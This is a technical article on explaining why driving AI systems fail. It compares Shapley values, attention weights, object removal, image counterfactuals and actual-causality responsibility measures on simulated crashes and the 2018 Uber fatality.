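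These rows are all correct, because each uses a different baseline. The first explains why the shuttle braked rather than carrying on as if the road were empty. The second explains why it braked harder than it would have for a trailer with dirty reflectors. An attribution is therefore incomplete without its baseline. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) recommends using the average output, since any single reference input can be arbitrary, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) acknowledges that the criteria for choosing a baseline can be unclear.

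People often justify Shapley values with a theorem that they are the only attribution with certain desirable properties. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that this means little in practice, because the formula can be applied to a network in many ways that give very different results. Some even assign credit to inputs that the network never uses. Suppose a network brakes at 3 m/s² when a trailer's side is visible, doesn't brake otherwise, and ignores reflectors, but the side and reflectors always appear together, in half of all images. If an analyst removes the side by averaging over images with the same reflectors, the average braking when reflectors are visible is still 3 m/s². The average over all images is 1.5 m/s², and the formula divides the other 1.5 equally between the two cues, so the reflectors get 0.75 m/s² of credit because they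 appear with the side in the data, even though the network ignores them.

### Attention weights

Many newer driving models are transformers, a type of network that represents each part of its input as a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, every token takes in information from the others through a weighted average. These attention weights add up to 1 for each token. They are a convenient possible explanation of the model's output because the model already computes them. If the token that sets the speed has a weight of 0.6 on the car ahead and 0.01 on a parked van, one might conclude that the car ahead determined the speed.

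*Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) stresses that an attention weight measures how much of an object's information flows into another token, not how much the object affects the output. Later layers may discard the information, or the contributions of two objects may cancel out.

### Removing objects

A more direct test is to delete an object from the scene, rerun the model and measure how much its plan changes. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) places this "leave-one-out" method in the same family as Shapley values. Leave-one-out removes each input only from the complete scene, whereas Shapley values average the effect of removing it from the complete scene and from all the partial scenes that contain it.

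Hiding the trailer's side reduces braking by 3 m/s², and hiding the reflectors reduces it by 2 m/s². The effects again add up to 5 m/s² because each includes the 2 m/s² of braking that requires both cues. The method also fails, as the but-for test does, when two causes are each enough on their own. If two stopped cars each block the lane, removing either one barely changes the plan, so an analyst has to remove them together.

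How hard it is to remove an object depends on the model's input. In *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) used a model that takes lidar input, so they could remove a vehicle just by deleting the laser points inside its bounding box. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a method that removes objects from a scene until a model's decision changes from "Stop" to "Go", which identifies the objects that caused the "Stop" decision.

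### A test of attention on PlanT 2.0

In November 2026, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used object removal to check whether attention identifies the objects that affect a driving model. They tested PlanT 2.0, a transformer that receives a list of surrounding objects, with their positions, headings and types, instead of camera images. Its developers trained it to imitate a rule-based driver in the simulator CARLA. The model plans 20 path points, which set the steering, and 8 timed waypoints, two of which set the speed.

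The test covered more than 80,000 simulated scenes from two CARLA towns. In each scene, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed one object at a time and defined its relevance as

R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m).

Here Δv is the change in planned speed, and ADE (average displacement error) is the average distance between corresponding points on the old and new paths. An object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1. Because R is the larger of the two ratios, a slow car ahead is relevant whether the model brakes for it or changes lanes to overtake it.

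The 2.0 m/s and 1.5 m are noise floors. PlanT 2.0 is sensitive to the order in which objects are listed, even though the order has no meaning for driving. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured how much the plan varied when only the order changed and set each floor at the 99th percentile, so reordering the same objects changed the planned speed by 2 m/s or more in about one case in 100. The floors keep most of this noise out of the results, but they are high. An object that made the model plan to drive 6 km/h slower would count as irrelevant unless it also shifted the path far enough.

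PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight sets of attention weights ("heads") in each, and the study compared three ways of combining them:

- *Last* averages the heads in the final layer and ignores the other layers.
- *Sum* adds up the weights from all 64 heads.
- *Rollout* multiplies the layers' weights together to trace how information passes through the whole model, with an adjustment for information that skips a layer.

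Each method gives every object a score. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ranked the objects from highest to lowest score and looked for the first score that was more than β times the next. They flagged that object and all those ranked above it as relevant. If no score met this threshold, they flagged nothing.

They then computed recall, the share of relevant objects that a method flagged, and precision, the share of flagged objects that were relevant. No method did well on both. *Last* had the lowest recall and precision at every threshold. *Rollout* was more precise than *Sum* but missed more relevant objects. They also reported the results for *Sum* by road type, where "single-lane" means one lane in each direction.

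| Measure | Straight, single-lane | Straight, multi-lane | Intersection, single-lane | Intersection, multi-lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two relevant objects | no such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one object flagged | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects flagged | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

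These are best-case figures, with recall measured at a low threshold (β = 1.1) and precision at a high one (β = 2.0), so *Sum* cannot achieve both at once.

On a straight single-lane road, attention almost always identified the one relevant object, usually the vehicle directly ahead. But that vehicle often got the highest score even when it had little effect on the plan, for instance because it was moving fast. This is probably a result of training, since the rule-based driver that PlanT 2.0 imitates sets its speed by the vehicle in front. At one intersection, the vehicle ahead had the highest attention score although it was already leaving and had no effect on the plan, while attention missed the vehicle about to cross PlanT 2.0's path. Precision was still higher at intersections, probably because more of the vehicles there affect the plan, which makes an object flagged by any method more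 likely to be relevant.

The low recall in scenes with two relevant objects may be partly due to the flagging rule rather than the attention weights. At β = 1.1, the rule stops at the first drop in score of more than 10%, so it can flag both objects only if their scores are nearly equal. A method that flagged exactly one of the two every time would have a recall of 50%, close to what *Sum* achieved.

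The low precision is harder to explain away. Even at the strict threshold, roughly half of the objects that *Sum* flagged at intersections, and about three-quarters on straight roads, had no effect above the noise floor when removed. Attention also separated relevant objects from irrelevant ones poorly, even when it found the relevant ones. In scenes where all three methods found every relevant object, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez divided each relevant object's score by the average score of the irrelevant ones. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was about ten times larger for removal than for attention.

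### Why earlier studies favoured attention

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) had reported much better results for the original version of the model. In its test, a rule-based expert drove but could detect only the vehicle that received the most attention from the model. The expert kept 96.8% of its normal driving score, compared with 29.1% when it could detect only the nearest vehicle.

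This shows that attention was usually highest on the vehicle the *expert* needed to avoid. It doesn't show that PlanT's own plan depended on that vehicle, because nobody removed the vehicle from PlanT's input. Renz and colleagues did remove vehicles from the input of a second planner, PlanCNN, and the expert then scored 82.8%. But they applied the two methods to different planners, so the gap in scores may come from the planners rather than the methods.

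Gupta and colleagues compared PlanT's attention with human judgement. They hired 188 people with US driving licences to watch short videos of simulated traffic and mark the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they took over the car. An object counted as important if at least three people marked it. They scored the ranking by average precision, which approaches 1 when the important objects are at the top.

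| Ranking method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| All objects equal | 0.159 |
| Object removal alone | 0.466 |
| PlanT's attention | 0.572 |
| Nearness to the car | 0.630 |
| Gupta and colleagues' full method | 0.710 |

Judged against the human labels, attention has some value, but plain distance does better, and object removal looks worse than both. Object removal tests whether an object affects the current plan, while the labels reflect what a careful driver would watch. Such a driver watches a car in the next lane because it *might* swerve, even if removing it would not change the plan. Gupta and colleagues' full method scored highest because it also simulates other vehicles braking hard, speeding up or changing lanes.

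A disagreement with human judgement can be the most useful result for explaining a failure. In one scene, removing a black truck made a different driving model, LAV, plan to slow down, which makes no sense on the road. Gupta and colleagues count this as an error in their importance score, but note that such cases can help find situations in which a driving model behaves unexpectedly.

### Editing the camera image

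A model that works directly from camera images has no object list to edit, so engineers have to change the picture itself. An image counterfactual is a version of the image with a small, meaningful change that alters the model's decision. Zemni and colleagues search for one by solving

minimise over z: L_decision(M(G(z)), y) + λ · L_dist(z, z_q).

G is a generator, a network that draws a street scene from a list of numbers z, and M is the model to be explained. The first term is small when M gives the opposite decision, y, for the new image. The second term is small when z is close to z_q, the numbers that reproduce the original image. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Without a generator, the search could return an adversarial perturbation, a change to the pixels that flips the decision but is invisible to people.

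The generator in *OCTET* builds each scene from up to 40 "blobs", which roughly correspond to objects and have separate numbers for position and appearance. The distance term favours changing only a few blobs. In one example, a model judged that the car could go left. Moving parked cars closer on the left reversed the decision, and so did adding a double line to the road. The model had therefore relied on the absence of obstacles. Removing objects could not have revealed this, because there was nothing to remove. In a user study, such images helped people anticipate a model's failures and find its biases. However, the models in these tests only made yes-or-no judgements about still images and did not drive.

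When an edit changes too much of an image, it is hard to tell which part affected the model's decision. According to *MaskDiME* (2026), most diffusion-based methods apply their guidance to the whole image, which may change its overall appearance. *SAFE* uses a saliency map to steer the edits towards the most influential regions.

Engineers can also choose an edit and see how the model responds. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) tried this on an end-to-end planner with a single front camera. A vision-language model looked at 1,000 scenes and proposed a suitable edit for 615 of them, such as turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian. An image editor then made the edits, while the planner's other inputs, its recent motion and route instruction, stayed the same. In one scene, changing green lights to red changed the planner's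 output from driving forward to a full stop.

Other edits went wrong. One added an oddly placed stop sign but also warped the scene and deleted parked cars, so any change in the plan could have come from either. Another put a pedestrian on the pavement, well away from the car's path. A third added a clear stop sign, but the planned path became only slightly shorter. Only the third suggests a weakness in the planner, and an automatic count of "edits with no effect" would have grouped it with the pedestrian edit.

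Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, took more care with their edits when they removed objects from real driving footage. They had to erase each object from every frame and every camera that showed it. Five people rated three editing tools on a five-point scale. ObjectClear averaged 4.61, and the others averaged 3.65 and 3.40. ObjectClear also erases shadows, reflections and glare. If the red glow of tail lights remained after a car was erased, the model might respond to the glow, and an engineer would then wrongly conclude that the car had no effect. Manalu and colleagues discarded scenes in which such traces remained.

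Even a perfect set of image edits covers only part of the input. Gagvani and colleagues ran their planner on 9,000 images, each with six combinations of route instruction and recent motion, and divided the variance in its internal features among the three inputs. The image alone accounted for 14.3%, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds, which a saliency map of the camera image would not show, came from the route instruction and the car's recent motion.

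### What the model ignored

A driving model can respond to relevant objects for the wrong reason. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, found this when they rearranged a simulated roadworks scene in which a warning sign stands in the lane with cones behind it. Their model, also called PlanT 2.0, normally steers around the roadworks. When they moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, the model still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they removed the cones and left the sign, it planned to drive straight into the sign.

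An attribution for the ordinary scene would give the cones a high score and the sign almost none. Since the car avoids the roadworks, nobody would have reason to worry. If the car later hit a sign with no cones behind it, the attribution would help even less, because the sign's score would be near zero, like that of any harmless object the model was right to ignore. Gerstenecker and colleagues found the fault by comparing the model's response with what a competent driver would do, and an attribution contains no such standard.

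In another test, they turned the car 10 to 15 degrees, as if it had begun to pull out around an obstacle, while oncoming traffic blocked the way. The planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. The rule-based driver that PlanT 2.0 learned from pulls out only when the road is clear, so the road was always clear when the car was angled in the training data. The model was responding to the car's heading, which removing only other vehicles from the input would not reveal. The model also repeatedly hit roadside fences, which no attribution method could score because they were not in its input.

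The shuttle has a similar problem. Suppose it was travelling at 36 km/h when it began to brake at 3 m/s². It would then have hit the trailer 3.5 m later, at the logged 32 km/h. To stop in time, it needed to start braking almost 17 m before the trailer. The Shapley values of 2 and 1 explain the braking that happened, but the failure was that the shuttle didn't brake during the 13 m before that. If the engineers compute attributions for images from those 13 m with an empty road as the baseline, the output equals the baseline output, so the Shapley values add up to zero.

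## What in the scene caused this particular failure?

The shuttle's engineers can also change the scene instead of the network. Suppose the headlights of a parked van and a floodlight at some roadworks were both shining at the shuttle's camera that evening, and each was bright enough on its own to hide the trailer. In simulation, the shuttle still hits the trailer if the engineers remove only one light, but it stops in time if they remove both. By the but-for test, neither light caused the collision.

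The theory of actual causality deals with the causes of particular events. In 2026, three studies by overlapping groups of researchers, most of them at King's College London, applied it to crashes of simulated driverless cars.

### Two arsonists and two rocks

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, describe two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. If both matches are needed to burn the forest down, each passes the but-for test. But if either match is enough, neither passes, and the fire seems to have no cause.

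In another story, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Again, neither throw counts as a cause under the but-for test, although most people would say Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't.

Halpern and Pearl describe such stories with a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others. For the arsonists, M₁ is 1 if the first match falls, M₂ is 1 if the second falls, and F is 1 if the forest burns. The equation is F = M₁ and M₂ when both matches are needed to burn the forest, and F = M₁ or M₂ when either is enough. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a chosen value.

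Halpern and Pearl apply the but-for test under changed circumstances. If two matches fall and either alone would start a fire, the first is a cause because the fire would have depended on it had the second not fallen. The second is a cause for the same reason. But this test alone counts too many things as causes. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock breaks it, Billy's throw also counts as a cause, because the bottle's breaking would have depended on it had Suzy not thrown. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for whose rock hits the bottle and restrict which circumstances an analyst may change.

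Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made the restriction simpler: an analyst may hold other variables fixed, but only at the values they actually had. In this version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. For some other value x′, and some set W of other variables with actual values w, the intervention [X ← x′, W ← w] makes φ false.
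3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions. (X can stand for several variables at once.)

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so an analyst may keep the variable "Billy's rock hits" fixed at "no". The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws. When either of two matches is enough to burn the forest, changing only one doesn't save it, so the matches form a joint cause and each is part of it.

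Researchers have revised the definition more than once because of counterexamples. In one, a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. Earlier versions counted the antidote as a cause of survival because it would have mattered if there had been poison. The 2015 version counts it only as part of a joint cause, together with the absence of poison. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, only that it is useful.

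### Sufficient and necessary explanations

Elimelech and colleagues studied a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. To explain a crash, they give each obstacle i a variable Vᵢ, which is 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if they remove it. Another variable, O, is 1 if the car fails in the same way as in the original crash. They determine O by running the simulator instead of using an equation.

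A set of obstacles S is a sufficient explanation if

- on an otherwise empty track, [S ← 1] gives O = 1, and
- no smaller set within S does the same.

A set N is a necessary explanation if

- in the original scene, [N ← 0] gives O = 0, and
- no smaller set within N does the same.

A crash can have several explanations of each kind, and they can differ in size. For the shuttle's crash, the trailer and the van together are one sufficient explanation, and the trailer and the floodlight together are another. The trailer alone is a necessary explanation, and so are the van and the floodlight together.

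In this model, no variables lie between the obstacles and the outcome. Holding the other obstacles at their actual values therefore changes nothing, and an actual cause in Halpern's sense is the same as a necessary explanation.

Yaacov and colleagues match each kind of explanation to a purpose. Engineers can generate more examples of a rare failure by keeping the features in a sufficient explanation unchanged and varying the rest of the scene. To prevent the failure, they need a necessary explanation, because removing one sufficient set of features may leave another that still causes it.

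In the paper's main example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents it, even though those two obstacles alone could not have caused it.

### Degree of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern turn this all-or-nothing notion of cause into a degree of responsibility. They define it as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote already decides the result, so k is 0 and each supporter's responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change before any one supporter's vote decides the result, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6.

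For obstacles, the definition becomes

responsibility of obstacle i = 1 / |N|,

where N is the smallest necessary explanation that contains i. If there is none, the responsibility is zero. In the car example, suppose that {3, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6} are the only sufficient explanations, and that adding obstacles never undoes the crash. The car then crashes into obstacle 6 exactly when 5 and 6 are present along with at least one of 1 and 3.

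| Obstacle | Smallest necessary explanation that contains it | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | {5} | 1 |
| 6 | {6} | 1 |
| 1 | {1, 3} | 1/2 |
| 3 | {1, 3} | 1/2 |
| Any other | none | 0 |

A responsibility of 1/2 means that preventing the crash by moving that obstacle requires moving one other as well. Unlike Shapley values, responsibilities are not shares of a total, and here they add up to 3.

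Responsibility is also different from fault. Chockler and Halpern imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have none, but each has a "degree of blame" of 1/10, because blame depends on what a person knew. Likewise, a responsibility of 1 for the trailer doesn't mean that whoever parked it did anything wrong. The measure does fit some human judgements. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 review, reports an experiment on responsibility within groups in which the measure predicted people's answers better than a simple counterfactual model did.

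The assumption that adding obstacles never undoes a crash is doubtful for a neural controller, because an extra obstacle may make the car steer to the other side of the track and miss the obstacle it would otherwise have hit. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a crash that shows this, although the paper uses it to make a different point. The crash's only sufficient explanation is obstacles 7, 8 and 9, which reproduce it on an otherwise empty track. But removing obstacle 0 from the full scene prevents the crash even with 7, 8 and 9 still in place, so some of the other obstacles must divert the car when obstacle 0 is absent. Obstacle 0 has a responsibility of 1 but belongs to no sufficient explanation, so engineers can't work out responsibilities from a list of sufficient explanations and have to test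 removals from the full scene.

### Adapting the theory to a moving car

Researchers had previously used these definitions mostly for image classifiers, which receive a whole picture at once. A car encounters its surroundings gradually, so Elimelech and colleagues made three changes.

Only obstacles that the car observed before it crashed count as possible causes. An obstacle beyond the crash site can't have affected the car's path, but it still has to stay in the simulation because it can rule out a candidate explanation. If the engineers remove some obstacles and the car gets further than before, it may hit one that it never reached in the original run.

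*Quantitative Explanations of Failures in AI-Based Autonomous Systems* also distinguishes between types of failure, classifying crashes by which obstacle the car hit. In one of its examples, removing an obstacle leads the car to crash into a different one. If O recorded only whether the car crashed, the two crashes would count as the same failure. Comparing whole trajectories would be too strict, since the slightest change in the car's path would count as a different outcome and almost nothing would reproduce the original.

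This classification affects the results. If the failure is "hit obstacle 6", obstacle 6 has a responsibility of 1, because the car can't hit an obstacle that isn't there. Halpern and Pearl considered a similar device for the rock-throwing story, a variable that records whose rock broke the bottle, and wrote that it "borders on cheating" because it almost builds the answer into the model. Yaacov and colleagues call removing obstacle 6 uninteresting, and in their experiments they don't let the search remove the obstacle that the car hit. Engineers who want a repair have to check that the car reached the end of the track, because a run in which it misses obstacle 6 and hits obstacle 2 also gives O = 0.

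Finally, Elimelech and colleagues keep the shape of the track fixed. Unlike an obstacle, the track can't be removed from a scene, and the obstacles' positions depend on its shape. The researchers argue that changing the shape would also change the type of failure. Because the shape is fixed, their method can never identify a bend that is too tight as a cause. The same would apply to the rain and fading light in the shuttle's case if engineers treated them as fixed features of the whole scene.

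### How the search works

With n obstacles there are 2ⁿ sets to try, or 32,768 for 15 obstacles, and each one takes a simulation run. Yaacov and colleagues shorten the search by estimating responsibilities first. To find a necessary explanation, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the original crash and list the obstacles that the car observed and that an engineer could move.
2. Intervene on a random selection of these obstacles and rerun the simulation. Do this m times, and record each selection that changed the outcome.
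3. Discard any recorded set that contains another recorded set. Give each obstacle a score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining set that includes it, or zero if there is none.
4. Rank the obstacles by score.
5. Remove the top obstacle from the original scene, then the top two, and so on, until the outcome changes.
6. Search within the removed set for a smaller one that also changes the outcome.

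Suppose three random removals prevent the crash in the car example: {1, 3, 4}, {1, 3} and {2, 5}. The algorithm discards {1, 3, 4} because it contains {1, 3}. Obstacles 1, 2, 3 and 5 then all score 1/2. Two of these scores are wrong, since obstacle 2 should score 0 and obstacle 5 should score 1. If the algorithm breaks the tie in numerical order, it removes obstacle 1, then 1 and 2, then 1, 2 and 3, and the last of these removals prevents the crash. It then searches within {1, 2, 3} and finds {1, 3}, which is a correct necessary explanation.

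Poor estimates therefore lead to extra runs but don't make the answer invalid. In the worst case, the algorithm removes every movable obstacle before it starts to narrow them down. It assumes that removing all of them would prevent the crash.

Elimelech and colleagues introduced the version for sufficient explanations. It uses the same kind of ranking, but starts by keeping only the top-ranked obstacle, then the top two, and so on, until the original crash happens again.

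### How many runs the search saves

Elimelech and colleagues tested their version on 32 crashes in LiteRacer, a simple driving simulator, with eight for each number of obstacles. They compared it with an exhaustive search that tried every set of observed obstacles. These are the median numbers of simulation runs, including the random samples used to estimate responsibility.

| Obstacles | Exhaustive search | Guided, 100 samples | Guided, 200 samples | Guided, 300 samples |
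|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

With six obstacles, there are only 64 sets to try, so sampling alone takes more runs than exhaustive search. With 15 obstacles and 200 samples, guided search needed about a third as many runs as exhaustive search. With only 100 samples, it needed slightly more, because the ranking was poor. Half the time, it had to keep nine or more obstacles before the crash recurred, then search through the many smaller sets within them.

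Both methods found explanations of the same median size, between two and three obstacles. When Elimelech and colleagues skipped the final narrowing step, guided search with 100 samples took only 105 to 109 runs, but the median explanation for the 15-obstacle scenes grew from 3 obstacles to 9.5.

The exhaustive search was also slower than necessary because it kept going after it had found an explanation. In the 12-obstacle scenes, the median of 1,024 runs corresponds to ten observed obstacles, and the median explanation had three. With ten observed obstacles and a three-obstacle explanation, a search that tried the smallest sets first and stopped at the first success would need at most 176 runs, about half as many as the best guided search.

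Yaacov and colleagues used this quicker kind of exhaustive search as their baseline when they looked for necessary explanations of 1,500 crashes. The crashes happened on 15 tracks, 12 in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, a more realistic simulator. The scenes had 15 to 19 obstacles, all of which the car had observed. With 50 samples, guided search still needed fewer runs on average than the baseline for every combination of track and number of obstacles. Overall, it saved 41% of the runs in LiteRacer and 19% in MetaDrive. The savings varied a lot. On one wide LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, the average fell from 264 runs to 60, while on a curved MetaDrive road with 19 obstacles, it fell only from 340 to 324.

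### From explanations to counterfactuals

An engineer may want to see a version of the scene in which the car doesn't crash. The closer that version is to the original, the more clearly it shows what mattered. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) presents DeCaF, a method for finding such counterfactuals. DeCaF learns from earlier runs to predict which inputs pass and which fail, uses the predictions to find a passing input close to the failing one, and checks the result in the simulator.

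In one example, a car's engine must stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute, but the throttle and brake settings over 50 seconds make it exceed that limit. DeCaF finds a passing version, or counterfactual, by changing two of the seven throttle values and one of the three brake values. It also derives a readable rule from the counterfactuals it finds. Part of the rule is to keep the throttle at or below 54.5 (on a scale of 0 to 100) for about the first seven seconds. The rule describes those counterfactuals and doesn't cover every way to pass.

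Two of the three changes in the example can't have prevented the original violation because they come after it. The engine exceeded the limit within the first ten seconds, but the brake change starts at about 17 seconds and the throttle change at about 36 seconds. These two changes might have prevented a later violation.

On 402 failing tests of three simulated systems, the best version of DeCaF repaired 82% on average. It repaired 93% of failures for both an automatic transmission and an adaptive cruise control, but only 59% for a line of five cars following one another.

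Yaacov and colleagues compared DeCaF with their own method, which spends a third of its runs finding necessary explanations and the rest moving only the obstacles in one of those explanations. They also tested a random search that could move any obstacle. Each method returned the closest scene it found that avoided the original failure.

| Measure | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
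|---|---|---|---|
| Failures avoided in MetaDrive (100 runs each) | 80% | 47% | 57% |
| Average distance from original scene, LiteRacer (19 obstacles, 400 runs) | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Average distance from original scene, MetaDrive (19 obstacles, 400 runs) | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

In LiteRacer, random search and the method based on necessary explanations both found a valid counterfactual for every crash, so avoiding a crash there is evidently easy. The explanations led to smaller changes to the scene. With 19 obstacles, random search changed the scene about three times as much as the explanation-based method did. In MetaDrive, the explanations also made the search more likely to find a valid counterfactual.

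The distances cover only crashes for which all three methods succeeded. DeCaF's counterfactuals were closer on average than those from necessary explanations in only one of 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles: a long, narrow LiteRacer track with 15 obstacles. DeCaF also took longer than the other two methods throughout.

However, the comparison probably understates what DeCaF can do. Ghazal and colleagues designed it for signals such as throttle and brake. They collected its training data through 30 to 50 searches per requirement, each with up to 300 simulation runs, which could total thousands of runs. Yaacov and colleagues gave every method at most 400.

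### Taking distance into account

Removing an obstacle is a drastic change, and the basic definition of responsibility ignores how small a change would have prevented the crash. A barrel that the car just clips and a wall that it heads straight for would both have a responsibility of 1, even though moving the barrel slightly might prevent the crash and the wall may have to move a long way.

Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues therefore let obstacles move as well as disappear, and define

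distance-weighted responsibility = 1 / (1 + d),

where d is the size of the smallest change to the scene that involves the obstacle and prevents the crash. In the crash with a single sufficient explanation, {7, 8, 9}, five obstacles have an ordinary responsibility of 1. From 200 random samples, the paper estimates these distance-weighted values:

| Obstacle | In the sufficient explanation? | Ordinary responsibility | Distance-weighted | Implied d |
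|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 9 | yes | 1 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 7 | yes | 1 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 5 | no | 1 | 0.38 | 1.63 |
| 0 | no | 1 | 0.36 | 1.78 |

The new ranking puts the three obstacles in the sufficient explanation at the top. To test whether this holds more generally, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues took crashes with 10 to 14 obstacles in the same two simulators and found every sufficient explanation for each. They then added obstacles in order of responsibility and recorded the share of explanations that was complete after each addition. The area under this curve is close to 1 if a ranking completes the explanations early. The distance-weighted ranking had a larger area in 74 of 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, and tied in the other. On average, the area rose from 0.16 to 0.33 in LiteRacer and from 0.25 to 0.37 in MetaDrive. The distance-weighted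 ranking also reduced the number of runs needed to find one explanation.

The ordinary ranking may be little better than chance on this test. A random order would give an area of about 0.25 if every explanation contained three obstacles, and about 0.17 if every explanation contained five. The paper doesn't compare its rankings with a random order. A weak result would not be surprising, because responsibility is based on which removals prevent a crash, while this test is about which obstacles are enough to produce one.

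The distance-weighted version also depends on how engineers measure distance. The paper gives each obstacle's position as a fraction of the track's width and a fraction of its length. If d uses those fractions, moving an obstacle a tenth of the road's width counts the same as moving it a tenth of the route's length, which might be a hundred times as far. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the user. Their rankings kept most of their advantage under a second measure, which compares the overall layout of the obstacles.

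### What these explanations leave out

In all three studies, the obstacles stand still and removing one has no effect on the others. In traffic, removing a van might also change what the cyclist behind it does. *CounterScene* (2026) shows that researchers can change how a road user behaves instead of removing it. In one recorded scene, a car joining from a side road gives way. *CounterScene* identifies this car as the one keeping the scene safe, makes it stop giving way, and generates a realistic collision. To explain an actual crash, engineers would have to do the reverse and turn the crash into a safe scene, for example by making a car that pulled out give way.

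The studies ignore sensor noise, so they need only one run per test. If noise made the shuttle hit the trailer in only 70% of identical reruns, a single rerun without the van would have a 30% chance of ending safely even if the van made no difference. Engineers would then have to repeat every test many times, in a search that already takes hundreds of runs.

When a failure has several valid explanations, each party can also choose the one that leaves it out. A lawyer for the van's driver could truthfully say that the trailer and the floodlight were enough to cause the collision, and the roadworks company could say the same about the trailer and the van. A search that stops at the first explanation might support either side, depending on the order it tried the objects in. Assigning a responsibility of 1 to the trailer and 1/2 to each light is fairer to both, but engineers can calculate these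 values exactly only if they test enough combinations.

The choice of variables limits the answer even more. Halpern and Pearl point out that oxygen can't be a cause of a forest fire in a model that has no variable for it, or that treats it as background. Likewise, if a model's only variables are objects in the scene, only those objects can be causes of a crash. The shuttle's network may have failed because its training images included hardly any glare. To test that, the engineers would have to treat the training data as a variable, retrain the network with more images of glare and run the same scene again.

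Even a complete list of explanations would not show whether perception missed the trailer in the glare or planning ignored a low-confidence detection of it, because in both cases the shuttle hits the trailer with either light on and stops when both are off.

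## Which part of the system went wrong first?

To find out whether perception failed to detect the trailer or planning failed to respond to it, the shuttle's engineers have to examine the data passed between components. Even a complete log may not show which component failed first, because errors carry over from one to the next.

### How errors travel

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) use the official crash report to trace the failure through the system. The perception module detected her 5.2 seconds before the collision but classified her as a stationary vehicle, and later as an unknown static object. When the label changed, the software discarded its record of her past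 movement, so the prediction module wrongly predicted that she would stay still. The planning module then planned a path around a stationary object, and the control module followed that path correctly.

The log alone isn't enough to determine which component was at fault. Wan and colleagues point out that prediction might have had a fault of its own, or that planning might have been unable to handle a jaywalker even with a correct forecast.

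The size of each error is a poor guide to which part went wrong first. Suppose the shuttle's perception module places the trailer 4 m farther away than it is. The prediction module starts from that position and adds 1 m of error by wrongly forecasting that the trailer will creep forward. The forecast is off by 5 m, the largest error in the log, but 4 m of that came from perception. If the shuttle can tolerate an error of 3 m, correcting perception prevents the collision, but correcting only prediction's own mistake leaves an error of 4 m and the shuttle still crashes.

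Many errors do no harm. If a detector loses a distant car for a few frames, object tracking may fill the gap, or the car may reappear in time. But a small error can have a large effect if it pushes a value past a threshold. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated car, driven by a program called LAV, that stopped in a roundabout because of a red truck ahead. The truck looked slightly like a red traffic light, which raised the program's estimated probability that it should brake from nearly zero to about 0.2. The program brakes fully whenever that estimate exceeds 0.1.

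### The substitution test

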